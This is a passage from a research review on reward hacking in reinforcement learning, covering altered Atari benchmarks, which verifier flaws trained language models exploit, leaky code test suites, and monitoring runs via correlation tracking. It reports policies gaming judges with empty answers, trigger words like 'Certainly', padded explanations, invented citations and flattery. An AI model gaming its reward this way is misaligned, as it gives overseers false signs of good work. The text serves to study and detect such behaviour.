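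Other changes to the environment can expose policies that exploit other simulator quirks. Moving a wall of the arena could reveal that a robot stays upright only by leaning on it. Adding noise to the agent's observations could reveal that a policy balances only because its simulated sensors are unrealistically precise. In CoastRunners, a tester could stop the targets from reappearing. The circling boat would then lose most of its points, while a boat that completes the course would hardly be affected.

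Akter and colleagues report no perturbation test of this kind in their reinforcement learning results. Most of the evidence here comes from altered versions of Atari video games, a standard benchmark in reinforcement learning for over a decade.

### Altered Atari games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) created 50 variations of 16 Atari games by changing values in the game's memory while it ran, because the games' source code isn't public. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down after the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work had found that agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the opponent therefore stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

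They trained agents on the original games and tested them on both the originals and the variations without further training. They also trained new agents on the variations and had at least three people play both versions. The table gives average scores for some of the games.

| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, changed game | New agent, changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
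|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The new agents' results show that most of these variations were playable. In Pong, a new agent did slightly better on the changed game than the original agent had done on the original game, so the original agent's drop of almost 29 points must come from what it had learned rather than from the difficulty of the new version. But it fell only to about the level of the human players, who lost heavily at both versions.

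Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of over 33 games and tested more kinds of agent. They argue that a drop on a harder version proves little, since the agent may adapt poorly, but a drop on an easier version shows the agent never learned the right skills. To check that the variations were easier, they had 128 people each play one game. People's scores rose on 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

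The human comparison probably overstates slightly how well people handle the variation. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Because the variation always came last, some of their improvement may reflect practice, but practice is unlikely to explain why people improved while the agents' performance collapsed.

A 2026 successor avoids the limits of editing memory. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote the games from scratch, so that a researcher can change gravity, speeds, the appearance of objects or the rewards directly in the code. They measure the effect of a change as

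PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|,

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of a player who acts at random, and the subscripts mark the modified and original games. Subtracting R matters because an easier game may also give a random player more points. If a random player scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, the figures above give a PC of about −0.79, so the agent lost roughly four fifths of its advantage over random play. On 15 rewritten games, PC was negative for most of the changes, including simplifications and changes that affected only how objects looked.

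### Brittle agents and gaming agents

Many of these drops have a simpler explanation than proxy gaming. The agent may be brittle, meaning that it pursued the right goal with skills that work only under the exact conditions of its training. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the original agent lost 22% of its score when the cars all became one colour. Car colour doesn't affect scoring, so there was nothing for the agent to game.

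Pong is a less clear case, because the agent that follows its opponent's paddle does win the ordinary game. If the true objective is to beat this opponent, J and H rise together and there is no proxy gaming, even though the method is odd. But if the designer wants an agent that can play Pong against anyone, the score against one predictable opponent is only a proxy, and the agent has raised it without gaining much of the wider skill. A test can show what the agent relies on, but the designer still has to define H.

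Kangaroo has a real gap between J and H. According to the game manual, the goal is for a mother kangaroo to reach her joey, but agents learn to stay and punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys scored 4.5 times as high as pursuing the manual's goal. This behavior in the original game is the evidence of gaming. The drop from 1,838 to 0 without enemies is poor evidence of it, because new agents trained without enemies also scored 0. Removing the monkeys removed the easy points, and the joey was too hard for the agents to reach within their training time.

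Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that brittleness causes much of the loss. They trained agents on the positions of objects in a game, using the same rewards for all agents. Some agents received each object's position on the screen, and others received its position relative to an important object, usually the player. The table gives the share of the score that each agent lost, aggregated over ten games, when the whole scene moved on the screen and when the game itself changed.

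| Agent | Input | Scene moved | Game changed (HackAtari) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer | Position on screen | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer | Relative position | 1% | 4% |
| Simpler network | Position on screen | 44% | 62% |
| Simpler network | Relative position | 5% | 7% |
| Image network | Pixels | 88% | 7% |

Moving the whole scene does not change the game, so the 50% loss must come from brittleness. On the changed games, using relative positions removed most of the loss, even though every agent had the same incentive to game the score. This comparison is less conclusive because relative positions also helped the agents play better and may have changed their strategies.

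The measured loss also depends heavily on the choice of games, changes and measures. The image network lost only 7% on the changed games, but Blüml and colleagues found much larger losses for agents that learn from pixels.

### Controls that separate the two

The most direct control is to measure H in the original world. In Kangaroo, for example, a tester can, before changing anything, count how often the agent reaches the joey. *JAXtari* provides object positions as data, which should make such counts easy. Perturbations are most useful when the designer can't measure H or doesn't know which quirk a policy is using, which is often the case.

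A tester who suspects a flaw in the scoring rule can rescore recorded behaviour under a corrected rule without changing the environment. For CoastRunners, they could replay a recorded race and count each target only once. The circling boat would lose most of its points, and a boat that completed the course would keep nearly all of its own. Brittleness cannot affect the result because the agent never has to act in an unfamiliar environment. IPT avoids the problem in the same way, by rechecking an existing answer instead of asking the model for a new one.

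Re-scoring doesn't work for a flaw in the physics, because the same actions would have different effects in a corrected simulator. The tester instead needs to compare the correction with another change that is about as unfamiliar to the agent but leaves the suspected exploit intact. Here are some invented scores for the boat race, with recoloured targets as the comparison.

| Policy | Original | Targets recoloured | Targets do not reappear |
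|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust racer | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Brittle racer | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| Robust circler | 120 | 117 | 6 |
| Brittle circler | 120 | 55 | 4 |

The brittle racer loses half its score when the targets stop reappearing, but it loses about as much when they only change colour. A tester who ran only the first test might wrongly conclude that it was gaming. Both circlers lose far more when the targets stop reappearing than when they change colour, because only the first change removes their exploit. No two changes are equally unfamiliar, so the comparison is never perfect, and it is better to use several comparison changes than one.

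A tester should also train a new agent in the changed world, as Delfosse and colleagues did for the original HackAtari. This shows whether the change made the task harder or removed points that any agent would have earned, though it does not separate brittleness from gaming. In the changed version of Pong, the original agent beat random play by only 20% as much as the new agent did. In Kangaroo, neither agent beat random play, so the test could not distinguish them. This control used to take a lot of compute because every change needs a new training run. It takes much less with the JAXtari games, where an agent can complete 100 million steps from pixels in less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

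### Who can vouch for a change

Every perturbation test assumes that something should stay the same. The tests differ in what that is and in how anyone can confirm it.

| What changes | Example | What should stay the same | Who or what can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | Turning a list into a paragraph | The text's quality | Careful readers |
| The task | Renaming the trains | Whether a general rule is correct | A proof, once the task's requirements are clear |
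| The environment | Making Pong's opponent stand still | The score of a policy with the intended skill | People who play both versions, and agents trained on the changed one |

A proof is much stronger than a panel of readers, but it still depends on the requirements. Whether a verifier should accept "50%" when the answer key contains 0.5 depends on what the question asked for, so *Where the Verifier Fails* separates ambiguous requirements from faults in the verifier's program.

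Changes to an environment are the hardest to confirm. Delfosse and colleagues warn in *JAXtari* that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes scores hard to compare. In Blüml and colleagues' study, one variation of the game Bank Heist made the police chase the player constantly but also raised the reward for each robbery. Whether this makes the game easier depends on how well the player escapes. Human players' scores fell slightly.

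A few changes to an environment provably leave a policy's behaviour unchanged. Moving every object by the same distance in the same direction preserves their relative positions, so a policy that uses only relative positions must behave as before. But the changes that are easiest to certify often preserve the exploit too. If a tester moved the whole CoastRunners course ten metres to the left, the lagoon and its three targets would move with it, and a policy that uses only relative positions would keep circling for the same score. To remove the exploit, the tester has to change the relation between the boat, the targets and the points, and no proof can then guarantee that a policy that races as intended would score the same.

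## Whether the weaknesses a test finds are the ones training exploits

A stress test can find many weaknesses in an evaluator, but a developer who plans to train a policy against that evaluator needs to know which, if any, the policy will exploit. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small verifier for mathematics answers that did very well on such a set. For about 450 training iterations, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades of the same policy. The two then diverged, and the grades fell steeply towards the end of the run. The verifier had been fine-tuned from a less accurate model that accepted many nonsense answers, yet the policy trained against that original model did not exploit it.

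### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine two measurements into a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × propensity × acceptance rate.

Propensity is the share of the policy's responses that show a given pattern before training. The acceptance rate is how often the judge wrongly marks responses with that pattern as correct. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 30% of the time earns about 3 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses earns about 0.7. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, even if the judge accepts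 another pattern more often.

To test whether training exploits the weaknesses a test finds, researchers measured how often seven LLM judges accepted 14 kinds of empty answer on 471 mathematics problems. These included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. On its own, the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on examples in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and rotated these shares across three starting policies.

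They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that fit the pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In six later runs they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

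| Prediction based on | First exploit named, 12 main runs | First exploit named, 6 two-pattern runs | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC measures how well each score separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the four main judges. The acceptance rate does almost as well as exposure, so an ordinary test of the judge already helps identify which flaws are likely to be exploited. The acceptance rate is much worse at predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first. The judge's overall accuracy does worse than chance because the more accurate judges tended to be exploited more.

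The two-pattern runs make the single factors look worse than they would in practice, because Lyu and colleagues chose each pair of patterns so that exposure and one of the single factors would give different predictions. But these runs are the strictest test of exposure, because the predictions were recorded before training began.

Exposure also explains why policies in *From Accuracy to Robustness* exploited a fine-tuned verifier more often than the model it came from, although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate overall. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against both judges. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

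All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a share q, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage (the weight with which training reinforces it) of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The advantage is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of responses, as it roughly did on hard problems, and about 0.7 if it accepts 64%, as it did on easy ones. On easy problems, a pattern that fools the judge 61% of the time also earns less than ordinary answers do, so training discourages it. Helff and colleagues' finding that models took more shortcuts on harder puzzles fits this explanation.

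Patching the worst flaw may not help much. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the first exploit stayed the same. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate did so in none.

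The acceptance rate matters more later in a run. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, because the judge accepted it more often and the policy was still producing it occasionally. A developer therefore can't rely on exposure at the start to predict how a long run will end.

The main limitation of this study is that Lyu and colleagues planted the behaviour they were predicting. The three runs in which they didn't plant it showed no exploitation. The policy produced the patterns so rarely on its own that it would have earned fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step even from a judge that accepted all of them. They also trained only one small policy, on problems with whole-number answers, and their detectors covered only patterns that other researchers had already described. A larger policy might find an exploit that these detectors don't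 cover.

### Training against verifiers when the truth is known

Lyu and colleagues could check whether a final answer was right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can also check the reasons given for an answer. A model explains why an access-control program, called a gate, allowed or blocked an action. The gate applies a list of rules to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features forced each decision.

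Suppose a gate blocks an action because the tool deletes files and the user is a guest, and the other eight features make no difference. An explanation that cites these two features has a precision and recall of 1. An explanation that cites all ten has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. The true reward is this F1 minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

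Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of flawed verifier. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. A "sufficiency" verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it gives both explanations above full marks. A recall-only verifier also ignores precision. Of the other four, one misreads some of the cited features at random, one confuses related features, one uses a gate with a missing rule, and one has a language model identify which features the explanation cites.

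Before training, they scored prepared explanations with each verifier and measured its selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true reward before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
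|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Gate with a missing rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

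Verifiers that rarely misranked explanations did little or no harm. Training with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led the model to pad its explanations. In one run with the sufficiency verifier, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and the true reward fell while the verifier's reward was nearly perfect.

The decision-only verifier had by far the worst selection error but did less harm than the sufficiency verifier. Nearly every response stated the right decision and so earned the same reward, which left GRPO-style training with nothing to reinforce in 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error by the share of steps in which rewards differ within a group. This product closely tracked the loss of true reward. The loss per unit was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that overrate explanations on average as for those that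 underrate them. As with exposure, the prediction requires measuring both the policy and the verifier.

They fitted this relationship after the first runs had finished, so its close fit to those runs is not a successful prediction. The later runs, which repeated the experiment with different software and models, are better evidence. There, the test predicted the kind of damage but not its size. The sufficiency verifier did some harm in all ten runs, clearly so in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

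The choice of test material also affects what a test finds. The LLM judge overrated the model's own explanations at the start, scoring them 0.884 against a true 0.731, so Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected gaming. On the prepared explanations, the judge was slightly too strict but ranked them well, and training against it did no measurable harm. In this single run, the ranking predicted the outcome of training better than the average error did. The sign of that error differed between the two sets of texts, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed property of the judge.

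### Test suites that pass wrong programs

In both of these studies, the researchers partly created the flaws themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors already present in the original tests for the MBPP programming problems. He registered the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before seeing any results.

Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 additional tests per task. He then scored both copies on new tasks, using the additional kind of test. The registered question was whether the copy trained with the original tests would score at least 1.5 percentage points lower than the other.

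The model trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of the other copy, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead. Both copies were scored with the kind of test that only one had trained on, which should, if anything, have favoured that copy. However, training improved either copy by only about two points, so there was little improvement for a bad reward to undo. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data do not quite exclude, would be more than a third of that improvement.

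The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, and a check that took little compute predicted before training which tasks would be affected. For each task, Zhang took 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of unearned rewards on the same task during training. On the tasks that the check marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlations for two other model families were 0.81 and 0.70.

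The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests more over time. Programs that failed the additional tests received 14.5% of the rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. In a registered follow-up with 800 steps, none of the 12 runs met the criterion for growth, although a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected for one of the two model families. Untrained models already wrote most of the same wrong programs, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones.

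In the first model family, the weak tests seemed to reduce progress by 1.6 points on new tasks that the check had marked as leaky. In the second family, the difference went the other way, and Zhang treats the finding as exploratory. His first two attempts to validate the labels for wrong code failed, so he audited all 2,821 suspect rewards instead. The audit classed 47.6% as rewards for code that was actually wrong. Most of the others came from faults in the additional tests or their inputs.

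### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Some researchers conclude that verifier errors matter little. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also train on MBPP, but they corrupt the rewards at random. In their main experiment, each time a prompt comes up, they reverse every test result for the whole group of responses with a fixed probability. At a probability of 20%, an 8-billion-parameter model finished within one point of a model trained on clean rewards. At 30%, it was about two points behind. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, and they do not claim that any level of error is safe in general.

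The mathematics explains why training survives. Reversing a whole group's rewards turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its noise-free strength. Reversals are equally likely for every response, so the policy can't learn anything from them.

Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicts whether code would pass, the results depended heavily on the judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. They ran each judge only once and did not identify an exploit,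 but we would expect this pattern from proxy gaming.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly on sums of decimal numbers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the wording of the response. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result, whereas the outcome was very different when the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

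In the "Certainly" runs, the model put the word at the start of otherwise normal working. Soon almost every response earned full reward, so nothing pushed the model to improve its arithmetic. In the "python" runs, it replaced the working with imitation code and a made-up output. The damage tracked how often the trigger appeared before training, multiplied by its conditional advantage, which is roughly how much training favours responses that contain it. This product is close to the measure Lyu and colleagues call exposure, though the two teams used different tasks and errors.

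So the difference between random and systematic errors explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Systematic errors can be fairly harmless. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format, and the errors only delayed learning. The errors in Zhang's test suites were also systematic, since the same wrong program passes every time.

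Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama model that collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed. In Arunkumar and colleagues' work, a verifier that misread 15% of features left the model worse than it was before training. With ten features per explanation, that verifier would misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰), so its error rate is not directly comparable to the similar rate in Plesner and colleagues' work. In both cases of harm, the rewards became too inaccurate to learn from, without the policy having to exploit anything.

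Training is probably more likely to exploit an error if the policy can produce it at will and gain from it on many prompts. Adding "Certainly" or padding raises the score on almost any prompt. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually earns nothing on the next task, and a correct program would have earned just as much on the first. This probably explains why Zhang saw no growth, although his models were small and his runs short. It also suggests that a stress test should record how many different prompts an exploit works on, as well as how often it works.

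### Testing a verifier before training, and again during it

Fuzzing is a way to look for software faults by feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers for mathematics, code and the structured commands models use to call tools. The fuzzer generates wrong answers of known types, such as a response that mentions the right number before giving a different final answer, and compares the verifier's verdicts with those of a stricter verifier.

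Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. These figures mostly confirm that the fuzzer finds the faults it was built to find. The step-by-step repairs are more useful to a developer. For example, requiring a marked final answer reduced the number of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120.

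One of the existing tools that Ray tested, a checker for tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong calls. This result looks better than it is, because the checker parsed none of the calls and so never judged their content.

Ray also showed that a simple search found an exploit in the faulty mathematics verifier within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. But the search chose from a fixed list of templates that already included exploits, and Ray did not train a language model. Fuzzing therefore measures the acceptance rate in Lyu and colleagues' formula, but not propensity. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensity from 4,000 responses per set of problems, about 5% of the number generated in one training run, so a developer could add this step with little extra compute. The step works only for exploits frequent enough to appear in the sample. Lyu and colleagues also mention that EleutherAI used fine-tuning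 instead of reinforcement learning to anticipate reward hacking.

Even a good list of weaknesses will include some that no policy exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in judges that grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A developer who stopped watching after 100 steps could have missed exploitation that began later.

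Error rates measured before training can also go out of date. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against a weak judge and a strong one, with a panel of other models as the reference. During training, it tracked the share of each judge's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this share grew from 39% to 65% for the weak judge on medical questions. The share showed no such trend for the strong judge, but the panel still rejected some of its newly credited criteria throughout training.

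## Watching a training run and intervening

An evaluator's errors can grow as the policy changes, so a developer has to keep checking the evaluator during the run. The most direct check is correlation tracking. At each checkpoint, the developer has both the evaluator and people score a sample of outputs, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation falls, the evaluator may have become a worse guide to what people want.

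The correlation also varies by chance because each checkpoint has a different sample, so Akter and colleagues measure its normal variation in an early calibration phase. They raise an alarm when the correlation drops by more than the average drop in that phase plus two standard deviations. For example, if the correlation averages 0.84 during calibration with a standard deviation of 0.05, the alarm goes off below 0.74.

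If the variation is normally distributed, this rule has a 2.3% chance of raising a false alarm at each checkpoint of a healthy run, and about a 21% chance of raising at least one over ten independent checkpoints. Calibrating on only five checkpoints raises the chance to about 7% per checkpoint, because five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

### Falling correlation in the summarisation runs

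Akter and colleagues tried this on models that they trained with DPO to write summaries, with one of two fixed judges.

| Judge | Correlation at checkpoint 1 | Correlation at checkpoint 10 | Alarm at checkpoint | Drop at the alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.12 |

Warning time runs from the alarm to the checkpoint where the model's human win rate falls below 50%. Across all the paper's experimental conditions, the median warning time was three checkpoints, and the middle half ranged from two to four. A model whose win rate has slipped from 70% to 55% is already worse but still above the threshold, so some of the alarms may have come after quality began to fall.

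The length of an early warning depends on how the start of hacking is defined. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a definition that is easier to reproduce. Hacking starts at the first training step where the gap between the proxy and a clean reward exceeds one set threshold and the amount of shortcut behaviour exceeds another. The reported start is the step that comes up most often across 12 pairs of thresholds. By this measure, policies exploited biases towards a certain tone or certain words early, and a bias towards self-praise later.

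A drop in correlation isn't always caused by proxy gaming. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.65, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is 0.84. If training makes the outputs more alike and halves the standard deviation of quality, the correlation falls to 0.61 even though the judge is as accurate as before. That drop is as large as the whole drop in the GPT-4 runs. The falling win rate is better evidence that those runs had a real problem.

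The correlation can also recover while gaming gets worse. Suppose the same judge adds 2 points to any answer with bullet points, which have no effect on quality.

| Share of answers with bullet points | Correlation with quality | Average overrating |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 1 point |
| 100% | 0.84 | 2 points |

Once every answer gets the bonus, it no longer affects the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores. A developer should therefore also track the difference between the two averages, which requires no extra labels if both use the same scale.

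### What the alarm costs in human labels

If the correlation starts at 0.84, a drop of 0.15 takes it to 0.69. Whether a developer can tell such a drop from chance depends on how many outputs people have scored. The Fisher transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

converts a correlation r into a number whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of outputs. It turns 0.84 into 1.22 and 0.69 into 0.85, a difference of 0.37. With separate samples at the two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is √(2/(n − 3)).

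| Outputs scored per checkpoint | Standard error of the difference | Size of the drop in standard errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

So 50 outputs per checkpoint are not quite enough to detect this drop reliably, but 100 are. Pooling early checkpoints makes the baseline more precise. With three baseline checkpoints of 50 outputs each, the same drop at a fourth checkpoint is about 2.2 standard errors. But if three people score every output, 100 outputs at each of ten checkpoints require 3,000 human judgments.

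This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Akter and colleagues that their system needs no additional human labels after calibration. Their protocol uses correlation trends throughout the run, but it makes human scoring optional after the fifth checkpoint and suggests scoring 50 outputs if more than 20% trigger an alarm. The judge's scores alone cannot show that people have stopped agreeing with the judge.

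The protocol also doesn't match the reported runs, because it allows no alarms during the first five checkpoints and the alarms came at the third and fourth. If the study's 1,200 labelled pairs were spread evenly over its 32 conditions and ten checkpoints, each checkpoint in each condition would have fewer than four pairs, far too few to estimate a correlation. The human scores behind the summarisation results may have come from elsewhere or been concentrated in a few runs. Until that is clear, a developer should budget for human scoring throughout training.

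### Why perturbation and tracking work better together

Asking for human scores only after EST raises an alarm would miss many of the cases where those scores are most useful, though it would save money because EST needs no new human scores. Akter and colleagues tested three kinds of stable exploit, using 150 examples of each that three annotators had checked. The table shows the share that each method detected.

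| Type of gaming | EST alone | Correlation tracking alone | Full detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident fabrication | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The full detector also checks whether the reasoning is valid. EST misses most stable exploits because their scores hold up under perturbation, but careful readers can notice an invented citation, and the scores they give then diverge from the judge's. Perturbations, however, can identify an answer that relies on its layout even when most other answers are honest and the overall correlation has barely moved.

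Within each type of gaming, the full detector outperforms the better of the two methods alone by only 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Combining them helps mainly because a developer seldom knows in advance which type to expect. EST also gives a clue to the cause, which a falling correlation does not.

The recall figures for tracking need some caution because a correlation describes a set of outputs. It can show that something is wrong at a checkpoint, but not which answer caused it. If the tracker gets credit for every exploit in a suspicious set, its recall may look good even if it also flags many honest answers, and the table does not include false alarms. Akter and colleagues argue that exploits that evade EST necessarily make the judge's scores diverge from true quality, and that the tracker detects this divergence. The first claim is reasonable, but the bullet-point example shows that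 a large divergence need not lower the correlation. If every answer contained an equally persuasive fabrication, the tracker could miss them all.

### Sorting changes by direction

A correlation also does not show whether the scores are rising or falling. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) instead sorts the changes between checkpoints by whether the proxy's score and an outside judge's score went up or down. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the proxy was a learned reward model. A Claude model and an OpenAI model were the outside judges and rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

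The main category depends on the proxy and the Claude judge. The OpenAI judge only adds a separate flag, called evaluator gaming, when the two outside judges' scores move in opposite directions. Abahana sorted 31 changes in checkpoint averages and 1,920 changes in the replies to individual prompts.

| Category | Proxy | Claude judge | Checkpoint averages | Individual prompts |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
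| Stable alignment | Up | Up | 7 | 100 |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | 4 | 127 |
| Optimization collapse | Down | Down | 5 | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Down | Up | 6 | 122 |
| Conservative stagnation | Flat | Flat | 0 | 748 |
| Mixed or ambiguous | Only one changes | Only one changes | 9 | 724 |
| *Evaluator gaming (overlaps with the above)* | – | – | 14 | 75 |

These categories separate problems that need different responses. In a collapse, the proxy score falls as the policy gets worse, so the correlation may stay high while the run fails. In under-alignment, the reward model penalises something the judge scores highly. This could lower the correlation just as reward hacking does, but it isn't evidence that the policy is gaming its reward.

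Checking individual prompts also reveals reward hacking that averages hide. In 3 of 12 training settings, some individual prompts showed reward hacking although the checkpoint averages did not. One of the three had only a single case. In one example, an early reply about tax software recommended two real products, and a later reply recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score rose, while the Claude judge's rating fell from 6 to 2 and the OpenAI judge's from 7 to 4.

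But many of the 127 cases may be due to chance. The proxy score and the Claude judge's score both changed on 448 prompts, and they moved in opposite directions on 249 of these, or 56%. If their directions were unrelated, we would expect about 224. Each judge rated each reply only once, and the default rule counts almost any change. When Abahana required a change of more than 0.1, all four cases in the checkpoint averages disappeared, but 105 of the 127 cases on individual prompts remained.

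The comparison between training methods is also less informative than it looks. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.5% of prompt-level changes, while DPO had none. But in the DPO runs, the proxy and the judge never both changed on the same prompt, so the detection method could not have found reward hacking. With only 64 prompts and no human ratings, the study provides weak evidence about how common each problem is, though its categories are a useful addition to a monitoring system.

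### Whether other models can replace the human scores

Human scores are the expensive part of tracking, so one alternative is to use several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out what this can detect. Shihab also co-wrote the EST paper.

Suppose each of J judges makes an error that consists of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. The individual parts have the same variance. Then

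variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean, so the shared error doesn't affect it. Here are two invented panels of four judges.

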